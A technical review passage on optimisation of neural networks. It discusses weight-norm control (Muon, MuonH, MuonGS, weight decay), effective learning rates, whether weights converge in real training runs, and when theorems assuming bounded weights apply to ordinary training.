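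Yuan and colleagues tested the theorem on a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. They first tuned two optimisers separately, MuonH and Muon with weight decay, then made each copy the other's run. The table gives the final validation losses.

| Network and final learning rate | Muon | MuonH | MuonH copying Muon | Muon copying MuonH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant, zero | 3.213 | 3.210 | 3.213 | 3.210 |
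| Standard, zero | 3.217 | 3.212 | 3.217 | 3.213 |
| Standard, 0.1 of peak | 3.238 | 3.238 | 3.238 | 3.238 |
| Standard, MuonH at 0.047 of peak | 3.238 | 3.221 | not reported | 3.221 |

In the scale-invariant network, Muon was faster early on and MuonH finished slightly lower, as in ordinary networks. Imperfect scale invariance is therefore not needed to explain the crossover. All the runs used a single random seed, so the final gaps of 0.003 and 0.005 may not be meaningful.

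The close copies in the standard network do not show that the norm is irrelevant there. Only the query and key matrices in the attention layers are scale-invariant in that network, so rescaling a gradient no longer gives the correct one. Yuan and colleagues instead rescaled the weights to the norm they would have in the run being copied, then calculated each gradient. MuonH copying Muon is then Muon written in different coordinates, so close agreement is almost guaranteed.

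The last two rows of the table concern a mismatch between learning-rate schedules. When both schedules ended at 0.1 of their peak, MuonH's effective rate also ended at 0.1 of its peak, but Muon's ended at 0.047 on average. Muon's would have ended at √0.1, or about 0.32, if its norms had followed the equilibrium formula, and at 0.1 if they had stayed constant. Its norms must therefore have roughly doubled after the effective rate peaked, so weight decay had not settled them in the way the noise model predicts.

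When both nominal learning-rate schedules ended at 0.1 of their peaks, Muon and MuonH tied at a loss of 3.238. Yuan and colleagues then lowered MuonH's final ratio to 0.047, so that the two effective schedules ended at the same fraction of their peaks, and retuned its peak rate. MuonH's loss fell to 3.221, 0.017 below Muon's. But Muon also reached 3.221 when it followed MuonH's effective learning rate throughout training, so the gain came from the whole path of that rate and did not require a fixed norm.

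### The same pattern in ordinary transformers

Better evidence about standard networks comes from Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained pairs of models with different learning rates and norms but the same ratio η/‖W‖ at every step. Across 26 comparisons, with models of up to a billion parameters, the average difference in loss between paired models had a median of 0.0025 and never exceeded 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one of their set-ups produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016.

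The ratio also accounted for the effect of weight decay. When Liu and colleagues removed decay from an AdamW run and restored the ratio by adjusting only the learning rate, the loss stayed within 0.005 of the original on average. In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly changed only the learning rates of MuonH and Muon with decay, and could largely reproduce either optimizer's validation curve with the other. They found no evidence that MuonH leads throughout training, and a faster-falling schedule that helped it early could hurt it later.

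These results explain why training with weight decay or Hyperball often has a higher loss early on but a lower loss at the end than training without norm control. Without that control, the weight norm grows and the effective learning rate falls too soon. Holding the norm down keeps the effective rate higher, which makes the loss noisier at first but moves the weights further. When the schedule lowers the learning rate, the noise fades and the extra progress lowers the loss.

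No one yet knows why the match is so close in ordinary transformers. Removing the normalisation of queries and keys raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Freezing the gains as well raised it to 0.018, even though this brings the network closer to scale invariance. The match also worsened when the learning rate and norm changed quickly together. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss, since two runs with equal losses can have quite different weights.

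### Letting the norm grow slowly

If the effective learning rate is what matters, there is no particular reason to keep the norm constant. Liu and colleagues kept the norm of one run roughly equal to that of a run with weight decay early on, then made it grow faster late in training. This run finished with a lower loss than the run with decay.

Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, turned slow growth into an optimiser in October 2026. A Muon update O usually has a component along the current weights, partly because of momentum. MuonGS subtracts it:

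Õ = O − (⟨W, O⟩/‖W‖²)W, and Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηÕₜ.

The remaining update is perpendicular to the weights, as the gradient of a scale-invariant loss already is. The squared norm therefore grows by η²‖Õ‖² per step, which is at most η²p, where p is the smaller dimension of the matrix. After t steps the norm is at most √(‖W₀‖² + pη²t). With η = 0.005, the norm of a square matrix with the usual initialization can grow by at most a factor of 1.9 over 100,000 steps. The limit for plain Muon is a factor of 501.

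Glentis and colleagues compare methods over a whole run by adding up the effective learning rates, C = Σ η/‖Wₜ‖. The distance the weights move between any two steps, divided by the larger of their norms at those steps, is at most √p times the increase in C. The table gives worst-case guarantees for a constant learning rate over T steps.

| Method | Growth of the norm | Guaranteed growth of C |
|---|---|---|
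| Plain Muon | at most like T | like log T |
| Muon with weight decay | bounded | like T |
| Fixed norm | none | exactly ηT/R |
| MuonGS | at most like √T | like √T |

Raising the learning rate does little to increase C in plain Muon, because the norm grows faster too. In 20,000-step runs with 160 million parameters, a 16-fold higher rate increased C only from 0.165 to 0.190. The best runs with weight decay reached a C between 0.3 and 0.4, and a lower loss. A large C allows the weights to move, but the movement may not be useful.

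Glentis and colleagues also prove a convergence guarantee that does not need bounded weights. For a smooth scale-invariant loss and a constant learning rate, the gradient with respect to the direction falls to order 1/√T at some point in the second half of T steps. The weight norm goes to infinity unless MuonGS reaches a stationary point exactly. The proof works because the directions form a closed and bounded sphere, so the loss's curvature along it has a finite maximum, and the growing norm shrinks the effective learning rate. The theorem covers a single matrix with exact gradients and no momentum, which is simpler than the algorithm in the experiments.

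Those experiments are evidence against the idea that a fixed norm is best. In long runs of models with 160 million and 400 million parameters, MuonGS beat MuonH, and Glentis and colleagues estimate that MuonH would need up to about 15% more tokens to match it. MuonGS also did better in two runs of a model with a billion parameters, about 135 million of which are active for any token.

The learning-rate schedule may again explain the difference. Removing the component along W is equivalent to weight decay with a coefficient that changes at every step, so the HyperTransfer argument still applies. If the weights are exactly scale-invariant, some learning-rate schedule would make MuonH reproduce a MuonGS run. Glentis and colleagues tuned the peak rate of each method but gave both the same schedule shape, under which the effective rate of MuonGS falls faster. MuonGS did better with that shape,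 but it might not if MuonH had a schedule designed for it.

### Fixing the spectral norm

Hyperball fixes the Frobenius norm, but one can fix the spectral norm instead. Yang and Aamodt (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution*, write both as minimising L(W) subject to ‖W‖ = R, with different norms. Ren and colleagues describe two spectral methods from 2026. MuonSphere rescales the weights after each Muon step, and SSO also chooses the steepest direction along the spectral sphere.

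Fixing a matrix's Frobenius norm still allows its spectral norm to change, and vice versa. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with the usual initialization has a Frobenius norm of about 32 and a spectral norm of about 2. If training fixes only the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm could rise to 32, which happens when the matrix stretches one direction and sends all orthogonal directions to zero. Ten such layers could stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 10¹⁵, compared with at most about 1,000 for ten layers with spectral norm 2. Fixing the spectral norm at 2 would therefore give much smaller smoothness constants in a proof. But the Frobenius norm could still vary between 2 and about 63, so this constraint does not fix the angular step used in the equilibrium analysis.

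Wen and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm partly to save computation. Rescaling an N × N matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm takes on the order of N² operations, while computing its spectral norm exactly generally takes on the order of N³. They expect the two constraints to behave similarly when no single direction dominates the matrix, and cite measurements from a large Muon-trained model in which no direction dominated. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026) also fix the Frobenius norm in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, but they add magnitudes that the optimiser learns separately, so the overall scale of the weights can still change.

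## Whether weights stabilise in real training runs

The equilibrium norm comes from a simplified model of training, so it needs checking against real runs. Measurements show that weight decay often stops norms from growing, although they may then fall as the learning rate falls instead of staying at one value. There is much less evidence that the weights themselves converge to a point, and in some large runs they do not.

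### Norms in runs with weight decay

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) document the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens. They used AdamW with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. The learning rate rose to 0.00045 in a short warm-up, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. The attention layers use query and key matrices to determine which positions in a text exchange information, and value matrices to compute what they exchange. The embeddings convert tokens to vectors at the input and vectors to token scores at the output.

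| Matrices | Decay coefficient | Norm during training |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 0.1 | Stops growing near 120–180 billion tokens |
| Value | 0.1 | Keeps growing, ever more slowly; grows most in later layers |
| Output embedding | 0.1 | Peaks near 100 billion tokens, then declines |
| Input embedding | none | Levels off near 250 billion tokens |

In this model a normalisation layer without gains acts directly on the queries and keys, so the matrices that produce them are scale-invariant. Their size levels off, which fits the equilibrium argument. The timing also fits, since 1/(ηλ) at the peak learning rate is about 22,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. No normalisation layer directly follows the value matrices, so their size affects the loss, and larger matrices may reduce it.

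The norm of the input embedding levels off even without weight decay, probably because of the learning-rate schedule. If every update is perpendicular to the weights and has the same length before multiplication by the learning rate, only about 4% of the growth in the squared norm comes after 250 billion tokens. A norm can therefore look settled just because the steps have become small. Donaghy and colleagues call the input embedding "essentially frozen" from that point, but they calculated its rate of change from the norm, and a matrix can change direction without changing its norm.

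Wen and colleagues recorded a different pattern in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, also trained with AdamW and a cosine schedule. The norms of the query, key and value matrices rose quickly during warm-up and then fell as the learning rate fell, as would be expected if they follow an equilibrium value proportional to √(η/λ). That value changes with the learning rate, so under such a schedule the norms have no fixed value to approach. If they followed the equilibrium exactly, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would shrink them by a factor of 3.2.

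Different decay speeds may explain why the two runs disagree. In Wen and colleagues' smaller-scale comparison of two AdamW settings, the decay rate ηλ was 0.0004, about nine times its peak value in OPEN-1B. If their large run used similar settings, its norms could respond to the schedule within a few thousand steps. By the end of the OPEN-1B run, 1/(ηλ) had risen to about 220,000 steps, nearly three times the length of the run, so the norms could no longer follow the schedule. The Muon runs of Yuan and colleagues are another exception because their norms roughly doubled while the effective learning rate was falling.

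There is therefore good evidence that the norms of scale-invariant matrices stay bounded under AdamW with ordinary weight decay. The evidence that they converge is weaker, because the learning-rate schedule changes the value they approach or stops the weights before they reach it.

### Norms in runs without weight decay

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, trained pairs of 1-billion-parameter models, one with weight decay and one without. They tested standard language models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. They trained each kind for one pass over 96 billion tokens and for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. In all four comparisons, the model trained without decay had the larger weight norm. These results show that decay restrains the norm, but not that the norm would have kept growing indefinitely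 without it.

The larger norms did no visible harm in the one-pass runs, where the models without decay learned faster. In the repeated-data runs, removing decay made the standard model much worse on new data but barely affected the diffusion model. Ni and colleagues still recommend decay for numerical reasons. The 16-bit format bf16, common in training, has only seven bits for the fraction, so it can represent only whole numbers between 128 and 256. If large weights push the scores for different tokens into that range, rounding can distort the model's predictions.

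In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues found that the weight norm of T5, a Google language model, grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps during pre-training. Updates of constant length that are perpendicular to the weights produce the same rate. Square-root growth is far faster than the logarithmic growth that theory predicts for classifiers under gradient flow.

Parameters exempt from weight decay can also grow when the other parameters are decayed. In an earlier version of the OPEN-1B run, a fault in the 8-bit arithmetic set the query gradients to zero. The gains in the query and key normalisation then grew steadily, and the overall gradient rose slowly from about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the fault. They also removed the gains, because the product of the query and key gains had no upper limit and could make attention concentrate on very few positions.

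None of these runs without decay reveals a limit on the norm that would hold if the learning rate stayed constant.

### The loss settles while the gradient does not

The weights may still be moving after their norm has stopped changing. With a fixed step size, they can converge under GD only if the gradient tends to zero, and under SGD only if the gradient on every batch tends to zero.

In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the gradient of the full training loss while training ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They used the standard schedule, in which the learning rate starts at 0.1 and is divided by ten every 30 epochs. Within each stage the loss levelled off, but the gradient stayed roughly the same length. The spread between the gradients of individual examples increased.

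They then tested several possible explanations. Constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave the same result, and extending the run at 0.01 from 90 epochs to 300 didn't shrink the gradient. Transformer-XL, a language model with a differentiable loss, behaved similarly on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the kinks in ReLU can't be the general cause. The gradient did go to zero on CIFAR-10, a set of small images that networks can fit almost perfectly.

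Later experiments in *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) also found differences between tasks. With the better-performing optimisers, the full gradient shrank on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and it grew on ImageNet, although the loss was still improving in both cases.

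With an L2 penalty, the gradient of L need not vanish at convergence, because the weights then satisfy ∇L = −λw. This effect is too small to explain the ImageNet result. At a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient's norm stayed at about 0.4 or more. With the usual λ = 0.0001, balancing that gradient would require a weight norm of about 4,000, or an average size of 0.6 for each of the network's 45 million weights, which is implausibly large.

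Normalisation causes a more serious problem. The gradient of a scale-invariant matrix W depends on the norm of W, so the gradient's length is a poor measure of how far training is from a stationary direction. The product ‖W‖‖∇L(W)‖ would be better, since rescaling W leaves it unchanged. The gradient's dependence on the norm may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found larger gradients at smaller learning rates. Smaller steps tend to leave scale-invariant weights with a smaller norm, which enlarges their gradients. Even so, the weights do not converge within a stage of constant learning rate, because a gradient that stays large keeps moving them.

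### Following the weights themselves

Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, recorded all 819,557 weights of a convolutional network during 200 epochs of training on MNIST, with dropout and an L2 penalty. By epoch 100 the network made no errors on the training data, yet the weights kept changing. Lipton concluded that they were crossing a large flat region and had not reached a stationary point. But the region might not have been flat, because the loss can be above zero even when the classification error is zero. The gradient can still enlarge the margins, the penalty can shrink the weights, and dropout adds noise to every step.

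Lipton also found that two directions accounted for 81% of the variation along the path, and ten for 96%. A random walk would give similar figures, so they do not show that the route was orderly. Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein calculated in 2018 that two directions account for about 76% of the variation in a long random walk in very many dimensions, and ten for 94%.

In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) used full-batch GD, so noise cannot explain their results. Their network had 83 parameters and one hidden layer of ten sigmoid neurons. It learned to classify flowers in the Iris dataset from four measurements, with no penalty on the weights. The researchers trained copies whose initial weights differed by at most 10⁻⁸ each, and measured the distance between copies by summing the absolute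 differences between their weights. At a step size of 0.01, the loss curves coincided but the copies generally drifted apart, even when they started within 10⁻¹⁴ of each other.

At a step size of 1, many copies separated exponentially in about the first 200 steps, as in a chaotic system. Danovski and colleagues estimated the average rate of separation from 500 starting points, excluding runs without a clear exponential phase.

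Copies that drift apart could still each converge, but to different points. When Danovski and colleagues instead perturbed the weights after 4,000 steps at the smaller step size, the distance between the copies mostly stayed level or shrank slowly, with occasional increases. At a step size of 0.01, 4,000 steps cover only 40 units of gradient-flow time, so these experiments cannot show what happens in the long run.

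In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) trained four copies of VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The copies had different starting points, and all were trained using SGD with momentum and a constant learning rate of 0.01. The weights of the second layer followed visibly different paths, but test accuracy settled into the same distribution in all four runs. They plotted the paths with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and distorts long distances, so the plot can't be used to judge how far the weights moved.

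For large language models, the noise model at least allows an estimate of how far the weights turn while their norm stays constant. If a query matrix in OPEN-1B kept the same norm from 150 billion tokens to the end of training, adding up ηλ over those steps gives a correlation of about 0.46 between the matrix at those two times, so it would have turned by more than 60 degrees. Over the last 40 billion tokens, the correlation would be 0.98 because the learning rate was so low. Donaghy and colleagues released checkpoints every 100 steps, so anyone can check this estimate against the actual weights.

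A falling learning rate can bring weights almost to rest wherever they are. Chandramoorthy and colleagues chose a constant rate partly for this reason, noting that a rate that vanishes too quickly forces convergence to arbitrary points, regardless of the loss there. The best evidence of convergence without such a schedule comes from small problems that the network can fit exactly. Even there, a vanishing gradient does not prove that the weights converge, because under the logistic loss the gradient can approach zero while the weights keep growing without bound.

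### A stationary distribution instead of a point

Zhang and colleagues propose that training converges in a weaker sense, in which the distribution of the weights becomes stationary. This distribution describes how often training visits each region of weight space, and it is stationary, or invariant, if a further training step leaves it unchanged. Individual weights can then keep moving while the average loss stays the same.

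Gradient descent (GD) on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂ shows how the loss can settle on average while the weights keep moving. The function's largest curvature is 100, so the classical limit on the step size is 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, GD converges to a minimum. With a step size of 0.04, it ends up jumping among a few points. The loss and the gradient then oscillate, but their averages over time settle, and the average length of the gradient is not zero.

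A simple calculation shows why averages are easier to control. Over T steps, the average change in the loss per step is

(L(w_T) − L(w₀))/T,

which tends to zero whenever the loss stays bounded. Zhang and colleagues build their proof on that of the Krylov–Bogolyubov theorem, a classical result about stationary distributions. They show that the time-averaged change in the loss vanishes for neural networks, without assuming a smoothness constant that holds everywhere.

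The same calculation works for any bounded quantity, so it cannot explain why the loss settles at a low value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns only the change in the average loss. The theorem also doesn't establish that different runs reach the same average. Chandramoorthy and colleagues assume that different runs reach the same average loss on each example, and offer the matching accuracies of their VGG16 runs as evidence. They then prove that if changing one training example has little effect on these averages, the average error on new data is close to the average training error.

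The stationary-distribution account still raises the question of whether the weights stay bounded. As Chandramoorthy and colleagues state it, the Krylov–Bogolyubov theorem requires a continuous update rule on a compact set, which in weight space means a closed and bounded one. In the one-weight logistic problem, the average change in the loss tends to zero, but no stationary distribution exists because the weight eventually leaves every bounded interval and never returns.

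### Why the movement can persist

Gradient noise alone can keep SGD moving, even with one weight and two examples whose losses are ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 0, but each SGD step uses one example and moves the weight to (1 − η)w + η or (1 − η)w − η. At η = 0.1 the weight never settles, and its long-run standard deviation is √(η/(2 − η)), or about 0.23. The full gradient equals w, so it has the same typical size. Meanwhile, the average loss settles to a long-run mean of 0.526, just above the minimum of 0.5.

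With η = 0.01 the standard deviation falls to 0.07. Smaller steps lead to smaller gradients in this example, but Zhang and colleagues observed the opposite on ImageNet, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation there. They also found greater curvature at smaller learning rates, which suggests that the step size affects which part of the loss surface training reaches.

Weights can move along flat directions without raising the loss, but something else must push them. In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero on the curve ab = 1, so plain GD stops there. Danovski and colleagues tested whether the weights in their networks were drifting at random along flat directions. A randomly drifting weight should travel a long way in total but end up near its starting point. They found no such weights, as total distance travelled rose in proportion to net displacement. They consider it more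 plausible that the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, keeps pushing the weights outwards because this makes correct predictions more confident.

Weight decay can keep the gradient from ever reaching zero. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, consider a network in which some of the weights, u, are scale-invariant (they call them positive homogeneous), and add an L2 penalty. The loss gradient is perpendicular to u, so it cannot cancel the penalty's gradient, λu. The penalised gradient therefore has length at least λ‖u‖, and the penalised loss has no stationary point where u is nonzero.

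Practical normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the divisor, which makes the loss well defined at u = 0. Stationary points can then exist, but only where the inputs to the normalisation are about as small as ε, and the curvature there is of order 1/ε. Ahn and colleagues also prove that, under technical conditions, GD from almost every starting point cannot converge to a stationary point whose curvature exceeds 2/η. With ε = 10⁻⁵, GD would therefore typically need a step size of order 10⁻⁵ or less to converge to one of the stationary points that ε makes possible.

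This result rules out exact convergence for a common training setup, but the penalised gradient may still become small. If λ = 0.0001 and ‖u‖ = 100, the lower bound on its norm is only 0.01. The result does not explain the much larger gradients that Zhang and colleagues measured, which did not include the penalty.

Weights can fail to converge without diverging. Ahn and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch GD with a step size of 2/30. With tanh or ReLU activations, the loss fell unevenly even though the curvature exceeded the classical limit. GD diverged without activations. They suggest that activations can make the loss flatter away from its minima, creating a bounded region that GD maps into itself. Such a region would keep the weights bounded without weight decay or a constraint, but their evidence for it comes from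 small examples.

### Late gradient growth and loss spikes

Weight decay can make gradients grow near the end of training. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run of Wen and colleagues, the gradients of the query, key and value matrices increased as the norms of those matrices fell. This is expected under scale invariance, where shrinking the weights makes the gradient larger even if their direction doesn't change. Aaron Defazio gave a similar explanation in 2025. Convergence is usually judged by whether the gradient is small, and by that criterion such a run moves away from convergence while its loss improves.

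If the norm falls too far, training becomes unstable. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, derive a threshold from the way curvature depends on the norm. Let ρ be the largest curvature with respect to u when u is rescaled to length 1. At length ‖u‖ the curvature is ρ/‖u‖², so GD can be stable only if

‖u‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2).

On the scale-invariant loss 1 − w₁/‖w‖, training can become unstable each time weight decay shrinks the weights below the threshold. At the minima of this loss ρ = 1, so the threshold is about 0.22 when η = 0.1. If the weights start with length 1 and point almost exactly in the best direction, decay with λ = 0.01 brings them to the threshold in about 1,500 steps. The small error in direction then grows at every step until the loss jumps. The large gradient lengthens the weights, which lowers the curvature and makes training stable until decay shrinks them below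 the threshold again.

Li and colleagues found that spikes were more frequent with stronger weight decay in a 187-million-parameter transformer trained on 100 billion tokens, and in ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. In a more controlled test on MNIST, they varied the decay in fully connected networks with four hidden layers. Networks with batch or layer normalisation had spikes, but those without did not. This supports their claim that the combination of normalisation and decay causes the spikes.

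Li and colleagues also compared the timing of spikes with a version of the threshold that uses curvature along the gradient. In small normalised networks, pronounced spikes coincided with periods when the weight norm was below this threshold. But they first filtered out brief crossings, which do not always cause a spike, so the threshold is a better guide to sustained instability than to individual spikes. In the transformer, exempting the feedforward matrices from weight decay made spikes rarer and lowered the training loss.

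The transformer runs with decay used coefficients of 0.5 and 1, five and ten times the coefficient in OPEN-1B. Their peak learning rate was also higher, so their peak ηλ was about 11 and 22 times as large. Donaghy and colleagues set their run to skip updates after a severe jump in the gradient, and only two batches in 80,957 steps triggered this rule. This was a single run with several other safeguards, including gradient clipping, but it suggests that such spikes need not be common at ordinary levels of decay.

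## When a theorem about bounded weights applies to ordinary training

The weight norms that researchers have measured mostly stay bounded, at least with weight decay, even when the weights keep moving. Theorems about constrained training may therefore apply to ordinary training. If a run never leaves some ball, constraining the weights to that ball would not have changed the run, so a theorem's guarantees for the constrained run should also hold for the ordinary one.

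### Identical runs inside a ball

The core of this argument has a short proof. Let C be a ball, or any closed convex set, and compare plain GD with projected GD:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) and vₜ₊₁ = Π(vₜ − η∇L(vₜ)), with v₀ = w₀.

Suppose w₀, w₁, …, w_T all lie in C. If vₜ = wₜ at some step before T, both algorithms compute the same trial point, wₜ₊₁. This point is in C, so the projection does not change it and vₜ₊₁ = wₜ₊₁. By induction, the two runs agree up to step T. The same holds for SGD if both runs use the same examples in the same order, and for momentum or Adam if the projection changes only the weights, not the optimiser's running averages.

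If the projected run never needs the projection in its first T steps, everything true of those steps is also true of the ordinary run. The guarantee about the gradient also becomes stronger. The descent argument for projected GD guarantees only that some step is short, and the gradient can still be large there if the weights are at the edge of C, whereas a short step in a run that never needs the projection means the gradient is small.

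*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) uses an informal version of the argument. Attention layers multiply some weight matrices in pairs, as ABᵀ. Under gradient flow with an L2 penalty, the difference AᵀA − BᵀB shrinks like e^(−2λt), whatever the size of the weights. Where this difference is zero, the L2 penalty equals λ times the sum of the singular values of ABᵀ, which favours low-rank matrices. The paper proves that the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially fast if A and B stay bounded. Kobayashi and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that practitioners often tune their settings until training is stable, and that the theorem is meant for such runs.

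The defence works well here because the theorem barely depends on the bound. The gap between the penalties is at most a multiple of e^(−λt) times the size of the matrices, so it goes to zero even if the matrices grow, as long as they grow more slowly than e^(λt). Most convergence theorems depend much more on the bound, because it determines the step size.

Terekhov (2025), in *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks*, proves rather than assumes that the projection never changes the weights. SGD starts at distance less than r₀ from a minimiser, and the loss is convex on a ball of larger radius r around that minimiser. Because of this convexity, the average gradient never pushes the weights away from the minimiser. Only noise and the finite step length can, and with a small enough step size their combined effect on the squared distance stays below r² − r₀² with high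 probability. The run then stays in the convex region, where a classical theorem for convex losses applies.

Terekhov acknowledges that local convexity generally fails in over-parameterised networks. In the two-weight network, the determinant of the Hessian is (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), which is negative when ab is slightly above 1, so the loss is not convex on any ball around a minimiser.

### Theorems that assume bounded iterates

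A ReLU network has no finite smoothness constant even when its weights are restricted to a ball, because the gradient jumps at every kink. Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, argues that results based on smoothness are therefore of little use for understanding these networks. For convex losses, the standard guarantee is that gradient descent brings the excess loss below ε in on the order of 1/ε steps if the loss is smooth, but 1/ε² if it is not. Ignoring constants, that is a thousand steps versus a million for ε = 0.001. In Kumar's experiments, convolutional networks trained faster with GELU than with ReLU, especially deeper networks, but batch normalisation removed the difference.

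Two well-known theorems for ReLU networks do without smoothness but assume bounded weights. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, replace the gradient with a subgradient. At a kink, this can be any average of the limits of nearby gradients, so the slope of ReLU at zero can be any number from 0 to 1. A point is critical if zero is one of its subgradients. The theorem assumes that:

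- the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares;
- the noise averages to zero, with a variance that is bounded on every bounded set;
- the weights stay bounded with probability 1.

It concludes that, with probability 1, the loss converges and every limit point of the weights is critical.

The proof joins the iterates with straight lines to form a path in continuous time. As the steps shrink, the noise averages out and later stretches of the path come closer to solutions of a non-smooth gradient flow. Bounded weights guarantee that these stretches have limits. The proof also requires the loss to fall along the flow unless the flow starts at a critical point. Davis and colleagues show that this holds for a class of functions that includes all popular deep learning architectures, though it can fail for pathological functions.

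A critical point may still be a bad solution. If a single neuron max(0, w) has to output 1, every w ≤ 0 is critical, because the neuron is dead there.

A further complication is that training software does not always compute subgradients. For example, the function max(0, w) − max(0, −w) equals w, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation returns 0 at w = 0 if the software takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0. In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2019) define a broader kind of derivative that includes such outputs and still gives the correct change in a function when integrated along a path. They prove that limit points of SGD are critical in this broader sense, under which w = 0 would be a critical point of the function above.

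The theorem applies only to runs in which the weights stay bounded, and it assumes that such runs occur with positive probability. If the weights stayed bounded in only one run in a hundred, the theorem would apply only to that 1% of runs.

Neither theorem requires knowing the radius of the ball, because shrinking steps eventually become small enough for any ball. But neither gives a rate of convergence, and both restrict the step sizes. Kumar points out that practitioners commonly cut the learning rate by a fixed factor at regular intervals, which makes the sum of the step sizes finite. If the rate falls tenfold after each stage of equal length, the first stage contributes at least 90% of the total, however many stages follow. When the sum is finite, the weights can converge to a point that isn't critical.

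### Proving that the weights stay bounded

Later work by Cédric Josz and co-authors removes the assumption in some cases. *Global convergence of the gradient method for functions definable in o-minimal structures* (Josz, 2023) assumes bounded gradient flow paths instead of bounded GD iterates. It also requires that the gradient not change too abruptly on any bounded region, which excludes ReLU. The paper proves that GD converges, and that the smallest gradient norm in the first k steps falls faster than 1/k if the step sizes stay above some positive constant. Under further conditions, including that every saddle has a direction of negative curvature, GD with a constant step size converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point in a bounded set.

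The two-weight network satisfies these conditions. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so ab stays bounded. It also keeps a² − b² constant, and since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the weight norm stays bounded. But in the one-weight logistic problem, the weight goes to infinity under gradient flow, so the theorem does not apply.

Josz and Lai (2023), in *Global stability of first-order methods for coercive tame functions*, allow non-smooth losses and constant step sizes, but require the loss to be coercive, meaning it goes to infinity whenever the weights do. For any bounded set of starting points, they prove that small enough steps keep the loss below a fixed level forever and eventually bring it close to its value at some critical point. Because the loss is coercive, keeping it below a fixed level also keeps the weights bounded.

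An L2 penalty makes any non-negative loss coercive. Without a penalty, the loss of a ReLU network is not coercive, because multiplying one layer's weights and biases by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c leaves the output unchanged. *Stability of first-order methods in tame optimization* (2024) observes that one can instead assume that the iterates stay bounded for all sufficiently small step sizes. For networks without a penalty, this is a stronger form of the original assumption that the weights stay bounded.

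Other proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with the weights. For their Adam variant with decoupled decay, Ding and colleagues prove that the weights stay bounded if the gradient grows no faster than ‖w‖^ν for some ν below 1. With ν = ½, a growth constant of 1 and no rescaling of coordinates, the radius of their bound is at least 400 for a decay coefficient λ of 0.1 and 4 × 10⁸ for λ = 0.0001. For gradient flow with momentum, Kobayashi and colleagues give a condition that allows linear growth, but only with a small coefficient. Deep networks trained with squared error generally meet neither condition, because with H layers the gradient can grow like ‖w‖^(2H−1).

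### Choosing the step size before the radius is known

A theorem with a convergence rate uses β to set the step size, but β depends on a ball whose radius is unknown until the run ends. For GD, one can check the step size afterwards by recording the largest norm R that the run reached, finding β on the ball of radius R, and testing whether η was below 2/β. If it was, projected GD on that ball satisfies the theorem's condition and coincides with the actual run, so the guarantee holds.

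When the two-weight network starts at (1.55, 1.55) with η = 0.1, the norm of its weights never exceeds its starting value of about 2.2. This makes β about 8 and the limit on the step size about 0.24, so the run passes the test. Wang's theorem gives a ball of radius 24 for nearly the same start, and using that radius instead would lower the limit to 0.0023.

A run can also converge despite failing the test. For example, GD from (10, 0.11) with step size η = 0.03 converges, although the step size limit is at most about 0.013 on any ball around the origin that contains this starting point.

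A guarantee for SGD that holds with a stated probability for a fixed ball is no longer valid if the ball is chosen after seeing the run. One remedy is to list candidate radii before training, such as the powers of two from 1 to 512, and divide the permitted probability of failure among them.

### What a finite run shows about the limit

Plain GD and projected GD can take identical steps for a very long time and still have different limits. In the one-weight logistic problem with η = 0.1 and a start at zero, w stays below 14 for about 12 million steps of plain GD. Projected GD on the interval from −14 to 14 takes the same steps until then. It then stops at 14, whereas under plain GD w grows without bound.

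Defenders of the argument can reply that a finite guarantee is enough because every real run is finite. That reply holds in this example, where the curvature is at most 1/4 everywhere. With η = 4, the classical bound guarantees a gradient below 0.006 within 10,000 steps, and the true gradient by then is about 0.000025.

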